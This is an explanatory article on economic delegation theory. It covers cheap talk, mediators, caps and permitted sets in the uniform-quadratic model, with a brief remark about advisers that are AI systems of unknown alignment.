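# Delegating to an informed agent with different preferences: rules for using advice, limits on options, and AI agents

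## The problem and the standard model

Delegation theory is a branch of economics about decisions in which the party in charge knows less than someone else who wants a slightly different result. Take a company whose head office sets each division's yearly investment budget. A division's manager knows its machines, customers and orders, so she has a much better idea than head office of how much money the division can put to good use. But whatever that amount is, she would like somewhat more. Head office will overspend if it believes everything she says, but if it ignores her, it has to set the budget without the information she has.

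The economist Bengt Holmström, who pioneered the theory, ran into the problem in his first job, as he recalls in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström 2016). The Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom hired him to run a large planning model that would help top management divide investment funds among its 20 to 30 factories. When he toured the factories to collect data, the staff wanted to know which numbers to give him so that their own factory would get its share. After some months he advised the company to drop the project because the data were poor and he suspected people were shaping them.

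In economists' terms, the *principal* is the party whose interests the decision should serve, here head office. The *agent* is the better-informed party, who advises on the decision or makes it. The *state*, θ, is the fact that determines which action is best; the agent knows it and the principal does not. The agent's *bias*, b, is the distance between the action she prefers and the one the principal would prefer in the same state. The principal's *loss* is the average squared distance between the action taken and the action best for the principal, so a miss of 20 counts four times as much as a miss of 10.

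*Commitment* is the principal's ability to bind itself to a rule before hearing the agent, and to keep to it afterwards. Keeping to it is the harder part. Suppose head office lets the manager spend what she thinks right, up to a ceiling of 80 million, and knows that she always wants 10 million too much. She picks 60. Head office can now infer that the right figure is 50, and would gain by cutting her budget to that amount. But if she expects the cut, she will pick 70 instead. Levinthal (1984), in *A Survey of Agency Models of Organizations*, reports Holmström's conclusion that the principal does best to stick to the announced policy, even though it will sometimes regret the result.

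Levinthal also points out that the principal gains nothing by involving an agent who has no private information, and should leave the whole decision to an agent whose preferences match the principal's. Between these extremes, the principal will generally want to give up some of the choice and keep some.

### The uniform-quadratic example

A good deal of the theory can be worked out on one small example. The state θ is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, which means that every value in it is equally likely. In the budget case, 0 stands for the smallest budget that could ever be right and 1 for the largest. Somebody then chooses an action a, which may be any number, and the payoffs are

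principal: −(a − θ)²

agent: −(a − θ − b)², with b above zero.

The principal's payoff is highest, at zero, when a = θ, and the agent's is highest when a = θ + b. With b = 0.1, the manager wants a budget of 0.6 when the principal's ideal is 0.5, and 1.05 when the principal's ideal is 0.95.

Two benchmarks mark the ends of the scale. Suppose first that the principal gets no advice and has to fix one action for all states. Its loss is the average of (a − θ)² over the interval:

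∫₀¹ (a − θ)² dθ = a² − a + 1/3 = (a − 1/2)² + 1/12.

The first term is zero at a = 1/2, and the second does not depend on a. So an unadvised principal picks 1/2 and loses 1/12, or about 0.083. (The square root of that is 0.29, a large typical miss on a scale from 0 to 1.) A principal who knew θ would set a = θ and lose nothing. The agent's knowledge is therefore worth at most 1/12 to the principal, and any arrangement with a loss above 1/12 is worse than having no agent.

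The agent's average squared distance from her own ideal is 1/12 + b² if the principal picks 1/2 regardless of θ, and b² if the principal knows θ and acts on it. She therefore gains 1/12 when the principal knows θ, as much as the principal does. Before the manager looks at her order book, she wants head office to know what is in it as much as head office does. The conflict starts once she has looked, because she then wants head office to think the state is a little higher than it is.

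In the example, the principal and agent also always disagree in the same direction, which matters for the general theory. For any two actions with midpoint m, the principal prefers the higher action when θ is above m, and the agent prefers it when θ is above m − b. They disagree only when θ falls between m − b and m, where the agent always prefers the higher action. Holmström called preferences coherent when two parties who disagree about a pair of actions in one state never disagree the opposite way in another. Levinthal notes that without a condition like this, delegation will often be worth nothing to the principal. This is because a principal that knows which way the agent leans can guard against that bias, but cannot do so if the agent leans up in some states and down in others.

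For convenience, the model assumes that the principal knows b, b is the same in every state, the agent knows θ exactly, and there is a single decision. Later papers relax most of these assumptions one at a time. In *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026), the principal does not know how likely the various states are and prepares for the worst case. Ball and Gao (2024) study an agent who may remain uninformed unless the principal gives her a reason to find out. Kleiner's *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) extends the example to two independent uniform states and two actions, and Kováč and Krähmer's *Optimal Sequential Delegation* (2013) applies the original version to an agent who receives her information in stages. Notation also varies. *Random Cap* (2026), for instance, puts the agent's ideal action at θ and the principal's at θ − b, which leaves the gap between them unchanged.

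### Why there are no payments

The standard models also assume that the principal cannot make *transfers*, meaning payments that depend on what the agent says or does. The manager earns the same salary whatever budget she asks for.

A short calculation shows how much this takes away. Let head office charge the manager 2b for every unit of budget, and suppose that she weighs money on the same scale as the payoffs above. She now chooses a to maximise

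−(a − θ − b)² − 2ba.

Setting the derivative to zero gives −2(a − θ − b) − 2b = 0, so a = θ. She picks head office's favourite action in every state, so the loss is zero, and head office never has to learn θ. Head office can return the average charge, b, as a lump sum. The delegation problem would largely disappear if such payments were always available.

Such payments are often unavailable and sometimes illegal. For example, a legislature that relies on a specialist committee cannot legally pay the committee's members for the bill it wants. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) studies a principal who cannot commit to such payments, and applies the results to legislative rules and to the regulation of a monopolist that knows more than its regulator.

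In other cases the payment would be legal but ineffective. The charge of 2b has to reduce something the manager cares about. Charging her division only moves the company's money between accounts, so it influences her decisions only if her own pay depends on the division's results. Holmström tried something similar at Ahlstrom, proposing that factories pay for the funds they borrowed at a price set partly by a market-like process. He now describes the proposal as a failure and attempts to bring the market inside the firm as generally misguided.

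Bonuses for honest reporting have a related problem. In the 1970s several economists designed schemes under which a manager does best by announcing a production target that she can meet with some fixed probability. Levinthal describes a 1979 result by Conn that these schemes stop rewarding honesty once the planner also uses the announced targets to allocate scarce resources, which is what head office wants the manager's figures for.

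There remains the option of paying for results, which is the subject of a much better-known body of work, the theory of incentive pay. It starts from a different hidden thing. The agent there has no special knowledge when she signs the contract; what the principal cannot see is how hard she works afterwards. The principal sees only a result x = e + ε, her effort e plus noise ε, and pays her a fixed sum plus a share α of x. In the version that Holmström presents in his lecture, the best share is

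α = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″),

where r is the agent's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the noise, and c″ measures how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome. As the result gets harder to measure, σ² grows and the best share falls towards zero.

The case for pay weakens further when the agent has two tasks and the principal can measure only one. Rewarding the measured task then draws her time away from the other. If the agent only chooses how to split her time between the two, and the unmeasured task is essential, the principal does best to offer no incentive pay for either. Holmström gives the example of the bank Wells Fargo, which pressed its branch managers hard to meet sales targets. Some of them opened accounts that customers had not asked for. By the figures he cites, those accounts earned the bank about 2.6 million dollars, but they cost it 185 million in penalties and damaged its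 reputation.

Firms that find performance pay too blunt use rules instead, such as set hours, bans on outside jobs and required approvals. Holmström defends much of this bureaucracy as a substitute for bonuses that would do more harm than good. Delegation theorists go further and assume there is no performance pay. They ask how well a principal can do with rules alone when the agent knows things the principal doesn't.

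Assuming no transfers at all is extreme, since many managers do gain or lose some money from their decisions. Ambrus and Egorov (2009) let the principal attach tedious paperwork to certain actions, which imposes effort on the agent even where cash transfers are impossible. They find that this can be worth doing even though the paperwork is pure waste. Still, for a committee, a regulator or a head office that cannot observe what a good budget would have achieved, the assumption of no transfers is close enough to be useful, and it shows what limits and advice can do by themselves.

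### Origins, and the answers on offer

Holmström set out the first version of the theory in 1977, in his Stanford dissertation and a working paper, *On Decentralization, Incentives and Control*. A fuller treatment, *On The Theory of Delegation*, circulated from 1980, and economists usually cite the theory by the years 1977 and 1984. Part of it grew out of a question Martin Weitzman had asked in 1974, which was whether a planner should fix the quantity a producer makes, or set a price and let the producer, who knows her own costs, choose the quantity. Holmström added a mixed policy, in which the planner sets a price and also a minimum and maximum quantity. Once the price is settled, the planner still has to decide how far apart to set those bounds, which is the delegation problem of how much freedom to give someone who knows more than you do and wants something else.

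*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies the related case in which the principal makes no promise. The agent sends a message, and the principal then does whatever looks best given that message. Such advice came to be known as *cheap talk*, meaning that giving it doesn't itself lower the agent's payoff, nobody can check it, and it binds nobody. In the model, the agent conveys only a rough range for the state, and the range is less rough the closer the two parties' preferences are. Crawford and Sobel cite Holmström's 1980 paper, and the two lines of work have developed in parallel since then, differing mainly in whether the principal can commit.

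Head office has three broad options. It can keep the decision, listen to the manager, and allow for her bias as best it can. It can commit in advance, either to an *advice-use rule* that sets the budget for each possible report, or to a *permitted set* of budgets from which she may choose. Or it can choose *full handover* and let her pick any budget. Alonso and Matouschek reduce the design of advice-use rules to the choice of a permitted set, and in simple cases the best set is just a *cap*, a limit below which the manager may choose any budget. Full handover also takes some commitment, because head office has to accept a budget that it knows is too large by b.

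## Keeping the decision and listening to advice

Head office's simplest option is to ask the manager what she thinks and then set the budget itself. It loses nothing by asking, because it can ignore a figure that looks wrong or weigh her advice against other information, such as last year's accounts. It also doesn't have to enforce any limits or keep any promises.

In the uniform-quadratic example, a principal that understands the agent's motives can pick 1/2 whatever the agent says, so its expected loss from listening is never above 1/12. If it hands over the decision fully, a sufficiently biased agent will leave it with a larger expected loss than if it had decided without any advice. This is a strong argument for keeping the decision if the principal cannot bind itself.

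The drawback is that the manager knows head office will use her words however it likes, and she chooses them accordingly.

### Why full honesty fails

If head office believed whatever the manager reported, she would report θ + b and get exactly the budget she wants. Discounting her reports would not help, because she would pad them to match, just as she would pad her chosen budget if she expected a cut. If head office subtracted a fixed amount k, she would report θ + b + k and still get θ + b.

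The principal cannot fix this by interpreting the agent's reports more cleverly. Suppose the agent can obtain either of two actions, u and v, with u < v, by sending different messages. She prefers v whenever her ideal action θ + b is above their midpoint, or equivalently when θ is above (u + v)/2 − b. So she sends the message that leads to u only in states at or below that point, and a principal that hears it will pick nothing higher. This means u ≤ (u + v)/2 − b, so v − u ≥ 2b. Any two actions that advice can bring about must therefore be at least 2b apart, but full honesty would require a different action for every state.

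### What the agent can still convey

The agent can still give a rough answer. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither party gains by changing only its own), the agent in effect reveals only which of several intervals the state lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found incorrect statements in the original proof and gave a new one, but the theorem still holds.

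In the uniform-quadratic example we can work out the intervals by hand. Let there be N of them, with boundaries t₀ = 0, t₁, and so on up to t_N = 1. If the principal learns only that the state lies between tᵢ₋₁ and tᵢ, its best action is the midpoint, aᵢ = (tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2. The agent must have no reason to name the wrong interval. This requires that at each boundary she is indifferent between the action for the interval below and the action for the interval above, so her ideal action must be halfway between them:

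tᵢ + b = (aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/2.

Substituting the midpoints and rearranging gives

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b.

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. Because the manager always wants more money, head office learns her needs fairly precisely when she says she needs little, but much less precisely when she says she needs a lot.

If the lowest interval has length w, the lengths add up to Nw + 2N(N−1)b, and this sum must equal 1. Since w has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if

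2N(N−1)b < 1.

The loss follows from the lengths. Within an interval of length L the state has variance L²/12, and it falls in that interval with probability L, so the interval contributes L³/12. Adding these up gives

loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3.

The first term is the loss from N equal intervals, and the second is the extra loss because the intervals are unequal. Adding an interval lowers the first term and raises the second. Going from N to N + 1 intervals reduces the total loss exactly when 2N(N+1)b < 1, which is also the condition for N + 1 intervals to be possible. The principal therefore does best with the largest N possible given the bias.

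With b = 0.1, N(N−1) must be below 5, which allows two intervals but not three. Their lengths are 0.3 and 0.7, so the manager can credibly tell head office only whether the right budget is above or below 0.3. Head office then sets 0.15 or 0.65. When the right budget is exactly 0.3, the manager wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. The loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or 0.031, which is 63% less than the 0.083 loss with no advice.

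With b = 0.25, even two intervals are impossible, since 2N(N−1)b is exactly 1 when N = 2. If the manager sent a certain message only when she needed nothing, head office would respond to it with a budget of 0 and to any other message with 0.5. But even in state 0 she wants 0.25, which is equally far from 0 and 0.5, and in every higher state she strictly prefers 0.5. She therefore cannot credibly tell head office anything, and the loss is back at 0.083.

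Even a small bias makes advice imprecise near the top of the scale. With b = 0.01 there are seven intervals, the lowest covering about 2% of the scale and the highest 26%, and the loss is 0.0033. When b is small, the loss is roughly b/3, so halving the bias about halves it.

This vagueness hurts the manager too. Head office picks the average state given what it has heard, so its errors average out to zero, and her expected loss is head office's plus b². At b = 0.1 she loses 0.041, compared with 0.01 if head office knew the state. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) notes that an agent who could bind herself in advance to a way of reporting would choose to tell the truth. The principal would also gain from binding itself, because it would learn more if it could promise not to act on everything it learned.

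### When nobody listens

At b = 0.1 there is a second equilibrium, in which head office ignores the manager and sets 0.5. She then loses nothing by talking at random, which makes head office right to ignore her. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and it exists however small the bias is, because words in this model mean only what the two parties expect them to mean. There is an equilibrium for every number of intervals from one (babbling) up to the maximum the bias allows, so at b = 0.01 there are seven in all.

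The usual way to choose among them is to assume that the parties settle on the one with the most intervals. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further conditions, both parties prefer it before the agent learns the state, though the agent may not prefer it afterwards. If b is again 0.1 and the right budget turns out to be 0.3, the manager wants 0.4. Honest advice gets her 0.15 or 0.65, whereas babbling would get her 0.5. She would rather head office ignored her whenever the state is between 0.225 and 0.475. A single round of advice can thus reduce the loss to 0.031 at best, and only if the parties share an understanding of what her words mean. Head office must also know b to interpret them, which is a strong assumption for an AI adviser of unknown alignment.

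### A mediator who garbles the message

A principal may be able to learn more from an agent if noise is added to her reports. Goltsman and colleagues add a neutral mediator to the uniform-quadratic example. The agent reports to him in private, and he recommends an action that the principal is free to reject. The mediator helps only by adding noise, because the agent could send her full report or leave parts of it out without him.

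For example, in one of the best schemes they identify for b = 0.25, a bias at which ordinary advice is worthless, the mediator asks the manager only whether the right budget is above 1/6. If she says no, he recommends 1/4. If she says yes, he recommends 7/12 nine times out of ten and 1/4 otherwise.

The manager has no reason to lie. When the state is 1/6, she wants 5/12, which is halfway between the two possible recommendations. In lower states she prefers 1/4, and answering no guarantees it. In higher states she prefers 7/12, and she has to answer yes to have any chance of it.

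Head office has no reason to disobey either. If it hears 7/12, it knows the state is between 1/6 and 1, and 7/12 is the midpoint of that range. If it hears 1/4, there is a two-thirds chance that the manager said no, in which case the state averages 1/12, and a one-third chance that the mediator garbled a yes, in which case the state averages 7/12. The overall average is 1/4, so following the recommendation is the best head office can do.

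Without the noise, the scheme would fail. Head office would respond to a "no" with a budget of 1/12, so a manager whose right budget was just below 1/6 would say "yes" instead. The garbled answers raise the budget that follows a "no", which makes her willing to answer truthfully. The loss falls from 0.083 to 0.0625.

Goltsman and colleagues prove that no mediator can bring the loss below b(1−b)/3 for biases up to 1/2, and that their scheme reaches this bound. Behind the bound is a formula that covers every kind of talk in the example, mediated or not, as long as the principal remains free to choose:

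loss = (b(1−b) + ℓ)/3,

where ℓ is the agent's own expected loss in state 0. Her incentive to report honestly fixes how her payoff changes from one state to the next, and the principal's freedom fixes her average loss at b² more than its own. Together these leave only ℓ to vary. The best a mediator can do is make ℓ zero by giving the agent exactly what she wants, an action of b, when the state is lowest. In the two-interval equilibrium at b = 0.1 she gets 0.15 in state 0 when she wants 0.1, so ℓ is 0.0025 and the formula gives 0.031, as before.

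| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Loss with one round of advice | Loss with the best mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

The mediator helps little when the bias b is small. He helps most at b = 0.25, where direct advice has just stopped conveying any information. Above b = 0.5, no form of communication helps.

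An unreliable channel can take the mediator's place. In *Noisy talk*, by Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), each message has some chance of being replaced by a random one, and the principal cannot tell when this happens. With the right error rate, the parties do as well as they would with the best mediator. Blume, Board and Kawamura trace the idea to an example by the economist Roger Myerson, in which the sender has a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time, and sends it in only one of two states. If no pigeon comes, the receiver cannot tell whether it got lost or was never sent. This doubt makes communication possible in a case where it would fail with a reliable messenger.

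The two parties can also create the uncertainty themselves, by talking twice. In a scheme by Krishna and Morgan that Goltsman and colleagues describe, the manager first says whether the state is above a threshold (0.2 when b = 0.1). At the same time, each party announces a random number, and the two numbers together decide whether a second conversation will follow, so neither party controls the outcome. If she said "below", head office sets a budget of 0.1. If she said "above", then with probability 5/9 she also gets to say whether the state is above 0.4, and head office sets 0.3 or 0.7. Otherwise the talking stops and head office sets 0.6. A manager whose right budget is just under 0.2 would like 0.3, but if she exaggerated she could end up with 0.6, and that risk is just enough to stop her. The loss is 0.030, the same as with the best mediator. This kind of talk matches the best mediator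 only when b is at most 1/8. When b is between 1/8 and 1/2, no finite number of rounds does as well as the mediator.

All these schemes rely on keeping some information from head office. If head office could read the mediator's notes, the manager would be talking to it directly again, and the gain would disappear.

### More advisers, or more dimensions

Head office could also ask someone else. In *A model of expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan let the principal consult two experts one after the other. If both are biased in the same direction, consulting the second never helps, so head office gains nothing by asking another manager who also wants larger budgets. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, and a longer debate that allows rebuttals can reveal the whole truth.

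Asking two experts at the same time lets head office compare their answers. If it could commit, it would threaten to choose something both of them hate whenever they disagree. Without commitment, it would carry out that threat only if the disagreement led it to believe something that justified the punishment. Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, argues that such beliefs are contrived, and shows that the fully honest equilibria they support break down once each expert has even a tiny chance of being mistaken. Lu (2017) reaches a similar conclusion by requiring equilibria to survive noise in what the experts observe. Communication again reveals only intervals, and the advisers most worth consulting have small, opposite biases.

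Battaglini (2002) states that when a decision has more than one dimension and there is more than one adviser, full honesty is generally possible, however large the conflict of interest. Suppose head office must set a budget for machines and another for staff, and two managers both know the right figure for each. The production manager wants too many machines and the personnel manager wants too many staff, but each agrees with head office about the other budget. Head office should ask the production manager about staff and the personnel manager about machines. Neither can gain by lying, because each can influence only the budget on which they agree with head office.

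The method also works when a manager is biased about both budgets. If the production manager wants 10 million too much for each, head office can ask her how to split a given total and leave the size of the total to someone else. In the 1999 draft, Battaglini requires only that the ideal points of the principal and the two advisers do not all lie on one line. Each adviser then has a direction in which she and the principal want the same thing, and together the two directions cover the whole decision. The direction of an adviser's bias therefore matters, but its size does not. This helps explain why the US Congress might rely on committees with strong views. If policy had a single dimension, the chamber could learn less from a more extreme committee. Yet Battaglini cites a finding by the political scientist Keith Krehbiel that a third of committees had a statistically significant ideological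 bias.

His opening example, the 1977 debate over the Clean Air Act, fits less well. Environmental groups spoke almost entirely about health and the environment, and their opponents about jobs in the car industry. If each side was biased on the subject it cared about most, the House should have wanted to hear from each side about the other's subject.

The arrangement is also open to collusion. Suppose b = 0.1 for each manager's favourite budget, and each manager agrees to overstate the other's favourite by 0.05. Each then loses a little on the budget where she agrees with head office but gains more on her favourite, so her total loss drops from 0.01 to 0.005. Head office's loss rises from zero to 0.005.

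## Committing to a limited set of options

Advice conveys so little in these models because head office is free to respond as it likes. It can give up that freedom by announcing, before the manager speaks, which budget it will set for each thing she might say.

Suppose b = 0.1, and head office can add 0.1 to the figure the manager reports, approve it as it stands, or subtract 0.1 from it, with a cap of 0.9 in each case. All three policies lead to the same budgets, even though the first looks generous and the third strict, because the manager chooses her report to get the budget she wants. If the right budget is 0.5, she wants 0.6, so she reports 0.5 under the first policy, 0.6 under the second and 0.7 under the third. Whenever she wants more than 0.9, she gets 0.9.

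The same goes for any deterministic advice-use rule, which assigns one budget to each message. The manager finds her favourite among the budgets she can get and sends the message that produces it, so two rules that can produce the same budgets lead to the same outcome in every state, even if they respond differently to the same message. Conversely, head office can turn any list of budgets into a rule by telling her to name one from the list. Head office therefore only has to decide which budgets to allow, and Ball and Gao accordingly treat a permitted set and a deterministic advice-use rule as the same thing.

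In symbols, the principal chooses a set D to maximise

E[u_P(y*(θ), θ)], where y*(θ) is the agent's favourite action in D when the state is θ.

*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of two research traditions that developed in parallel, states the problem this way. It identifies an equivalent in active systems theory, called institutional control, in which the principal also chooses the set of admissible actions but judges that set by the result it guarantees instead of the average result.

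The equivalence covers only deterministic rules. A rule could instead assign a lottery over budgets to some messages. The manager dislikes risk because losses are squared, so a lottery could in principle discourage her from asking for too much, as a fine would. But Ball and Gao cite a result by Kováč and Mylovanov which implies that lotteries cannot improve on the best permitted set in the uniform-quadratic example.

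### The best cap

Suppose head office permits every budget up to a cap c. The manager takes θ + b if she can and c otherwise, so the cap binds when θ is above c − b. Below that point she overshoots the principal's ideal by b, and above it the action is c. The principal's loss is

L(c) = (c − b)b² + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ, with the integral running from c − b to 1,

which works out as

L(c) = (c − b)b² + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

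Its derivative is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at

c = 1 − b.

Putting this back into L gives

loss = b² − (4/3)b³.

The term b² is head office's loss with no limit, and (4/3)b³ is the amount by which the cap reduces that loss. The formulas hold for b up to 1/2. At b = 1/2 the cap binds in every state, so the manager has no choice. For larger biases, head office does best to choose 1/2 itself.

With b = 0.1, the cap is 0.9 and the loss is 0.0087, compared with 0.031 for one round of advice. With b = 0.25, direct advice conveys no information, and a cap of 0.75 halves the loss from 0.083 to 0.042. With b = 0.3, letting the manager spend freely would give a loss of 0.09, which is worse than having no manager, but a cap of 0.7 reduces the loss to 0.054.

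| Bias b | Best cap | Share of states in which it binds | Loss with the cap | Loss with one round of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 2% | 0.0001 | 0.0033 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 10% | 0.0023 | 0.0159 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 20% | 0.0087 | 0.0308 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 40% | 0.0293 | 0.0608 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 50% | 0.0417 | 0.0833 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 60% | 0.0540 | 0.0833 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 80% | 0.0747 | 0.0833 |
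| 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

A cap's advantage over advice is proportionally largest when the bias is small. The loss is then about b/3 with advice and about b² with a cap, so halving the bias cuts the loss with a cap to about a quarter. The manager also does better with a cap. Her expected loss under the best cap is (8/3)b³, which is 0.0027 at b = 0.1, compared with 0.041 when she can only give advice.

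The best cap is 1 − b because that is the budget head office would choose if it knew only that the manager wanted at least that much. With b = 0.1, the cap binds when the right budget is between 0.8 and 1, and the midpoint of that range is 0.9. When the right budget is between 0.8 and 0.9, a budget of 0.9 is too high. When it is above 0.9, both head office and the manager would prefer to spend more. Head office accepts this because a higher cap would also let a manager who needs 0.85 spend up to 0.95.

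Although the manager overspends in every state, head office should restrict only the highest budgets, because a ban helps only if it pushes her downwards. A cap does this because she has no higher budget to jump to. A ban in the middle of the range can push her either way. If head office bans everything between 0.4 and 0.6, she drops to 0.4 when she wants 0.45, but jumps to 0.6 when she wants 0.55. Her average overspend is still b, and her budgets fit her needs less well. In general, banning a band of width g in the middle of the range adds g³/12 to the loss. A floor could only push her upwards. Holmström proved that no permitted set of any shape beats an interval in this example.

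As the agent's bias falls, the best cap rises and binds less often. This does not depend on the uniform distribution. Ball and Gao show that, in a broad class of models where a cap is best, increasing the agent's bias in every state lowers the best cap.

Head office needs to know b to calculate the cap, but it can be somewhat wrong about b without losing much more. If it sets the cap at 0.9 and the bias turns out to be 0.2, it loses 0.031, compared with 0.029 under the best possible cap. A cap that is too tight does more damage. If the bias is 0.1 and head office sets the cap at 0.8, it loses 0.010, exactly what it would lose with no cap.

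Head office also needs to know how likely each state is. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) drops that requirement and looks for the rule that minimises the largest regret the principal could have in any state. That rule is a random choice between permitted sets that have gaps, so the simple cap depends partly on the principal having a definite view of the odds.

### The temptation to revise

These gains depend on head office not overruling the manager. Any budget she picks below the cap reveals the budget head office would prefer, so head office would gain b² by cutting hers by b. When she picks the cap itself, which is 0.9 for b = 0.1, head office has no reason to change it, because 0.9 is already its best guess. Head office would therefore like to overrule her in 80% of states, and doing so without warning would reduce its loss from 0.0087 to 0.0007.

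It could do this only once, because a manager who expects a cut pads her request. Head office would then cut by more and she would pad by more, with no natural stopping point. Her choices would become only messages, as in cheap talk, and the loss would be at least 0.031. A head office that can always correct the manager therefore loses more than three times as much as one that never can.

Head office may also be tempted to make exceptions. Suppose the right budget is 1 and the manager truthfully says that the cap of 0.9 is too low. Head office would like to agree, but she would say the same in every state above 0.8, so it learns nothing from her that it did not know when it set the cap. Only evidence that she could not produce in the lower states would justify an exception, and the standard model contains no such evidence.

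Advice-use rules and permitted sets produce the same outcomes, but they may not be equally easy to keep to. Under an advice-use rule, the manager honestly reports that she needs 0.5, and head office must then write 0.6 in the budget itself. Under a permitted set, the manager places the orders herself, and head office would have to undo them to break its commitment. This is a reason to let her act. A principal that deals with a series of agents may also keep its word to protect its reputation. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) finds that a cap remains the best arrangement in that setting when the bias is small.

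### When a limited choice is worth giving

The uniform-quadratic example is a special case, so economists have asked how far its results generalize. Let the state follow any distribution with density f, and let the principal's ideal action y_P and the agent's ideal action y_A both depend on the state. Each party's loss is still the squared distance between the action taken and their ideal action.

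Alonso and Matouschek analyse when the principal gains anything from giving the agent a choice, and a short argument yields a test. Without the agent, the principal would pick its average ideal action; call this y₀. Suppose it now offers one higher action as well, and let r be the midpoint between the two. The agent takes the higher action whenever she wants more than r. This benefits the principal exactly when its own ideal, averaged over those states, is also above r:

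E[y_P | y_A > r] > r, for some r above y₀.

A mirror-image condition applies to offering a lower action. If neither condition holds for any r, no permitted set beats y₀, because a larger set amounts to a series of such pairwise choices, none of which is worth offering. So the agent's wish for a higher action must be good evidence that a higher action is right. In the uniform-quadratic example, the agent wants more than r when θ is above r − b, and the average state in that range is (1 + r − b)/2. This average is above r only if r is below 1 − b. Since r must also be above 1/2, such an r exists only if b is below 1/2, which is the same limit as before.

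### When a single interval is best

If some choice is worth giving, the next question is whether the permitted set should be one unbroken interval. Alonso and Matouschek answer it with a function that they call the backward bias:

T(r) = P(y_A ≤ r) × (r − E[y_P | y_A ≤ r]).

It measures how far r exceeds what the principal wants, on average, in the states where the agent wants r or less, weighted by how often those states occur. Now take a permitted set with a gap from u to v, and let m be the midpoint of the gap. If the principal fills the gap, its payoff changes by

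2 × [∫ T(r) dr − (v − u)T(m)], with the integral running from u to v.

This is positive whenever T is convex (curved upwards), because the average of a convex function over an interval is higher than its value at the midpoint. In the uniform-quadratic example, T(r) = (r² − b²)/2, so the formula gives g³/12 for a gap of width g, as above. *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022), which applies the result to a regulator of contract quality, summarises it by saying that if T is strictly convex, the best set contains no decision, one decision or an interval of decisions.

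When the bias is the same in every state, convexity becomes a condition on the density alone:

f′(θ)/f(θ) > −1/b.

In words, high states must not become rare too quickly as θ rises. If they do, most of the states affected by a gap lie in its lower half, so a gap more often pushes the agent down than up and may be worth having. Suppose the density halves every time θ rises by 0.1. The condition then holds for biases below 0.144. The smaller the bias, the more distributions pass, which fits Alonso and Matouschek's finding that an interval is best when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. The 2022 draft of *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* adds a convenient shortcut. With a constant bias, some interval is best whenever the density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm curves downwards or is straight. Many familiar distributions, including the normal and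 the uniform, have this property. (The interval may shrink to a single action if the bias is large.)

The same test applies when the agent has no expertise and the principal simply doesn't know what she will accept. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020), a proposer always wants the action 1 but faces a possible veto from someone whose ideal action v he doesn't know. With squared losses, T(v) is F(v)(v − 1), where F(v) is the probability that her ideal is v or less. T is then convex if F(v) − (1 − v)f(v) rises with v, where f is the density of F. In that case, if the proposer's best menu includes both 0 and 1, it also includes everything in between.

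Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, extended the analysis to payoffs that are not quadratic, giving one set of conditions that an interval must meet to be best and another that guarantees it. For squared losses and a constant upward bias, we can state what makes a cap at c optimal in two parts:

- f(θ) + bf′(θ) is at least zero in every state where the agent chooses freely, so no gap below the cap would help.
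- E[θ | y_A ≥ r] is at most r for every r above c, and equals r at c itself, so no extra option above the cap would help, nor would moving the cap slightly.

The requirement at c, that the cap equal the principal's best guess when the cap binds, generalizes the midpoint argument. Kleiner's draft shows that, in one dimension, conditions of this kind are both necessary and sufficient, agree with Amador and Bagwell's, and stay the same if the principal may use lotteries. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2019), in *Persuasion Meets Delegation*, reached matching conditions under weaker technical assumptions by proving that choosing which actions an agent may take is mathematically equivalent to letting the agent act freely but choosing what she may learn.

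The best permitted set is often still an interval when the action is more complicated than a number. In *Delegated Contracting* (2025), the principal authorises a delegate to offer contracts to a third party, and the best permitted set is an interval ordered by the delegate's type. Delegates below a threshold choose as if unrestricted, and all those above it offer the most generous menu allowed.

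### When the bias changes with the state

Melumad and Shibano studied an agent whose ideal action is a straight-line function of the state. Suppose, for instance, that the manager's ideal is

y_A = 1/2 + k(θ − 1/2),

while the principal's is still θ and the state is still uniform. If k is above 1, she overreacts: she wants too much when the division needs a lot and too little when it needs little. Here the principal needs a floor as well as a ceiling. With k = 1.5, the rule that each limit should equal the principal's best guess when that limit binds gives a permitted set from 0.125 to 0.875.

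If k is below 1, she reacts too little. T is convex when k is above 1/2 and concave when k is below 1/2. When T is concave, filling gaps in the set of options hurts the principal, who does better to offer just two actions.

Suppose k = 0.1, so that the manager wants a budget between 0.45 and 0.55 whatever the state. If head office permits only 0.25 and 0.75, she chooses 0.25 when the state is below 1/2 and 0.75 when it is above. Compared with a fixed budget of 0.5, this reduces head office's loss from 0.083 to 0.021 but raises hers from 0.0008 to 0.051, so she would rather not be consulted. Head office doesn't need to commit here, because 0.25 and 0.75 are also its best responses to learning which half the state is in.

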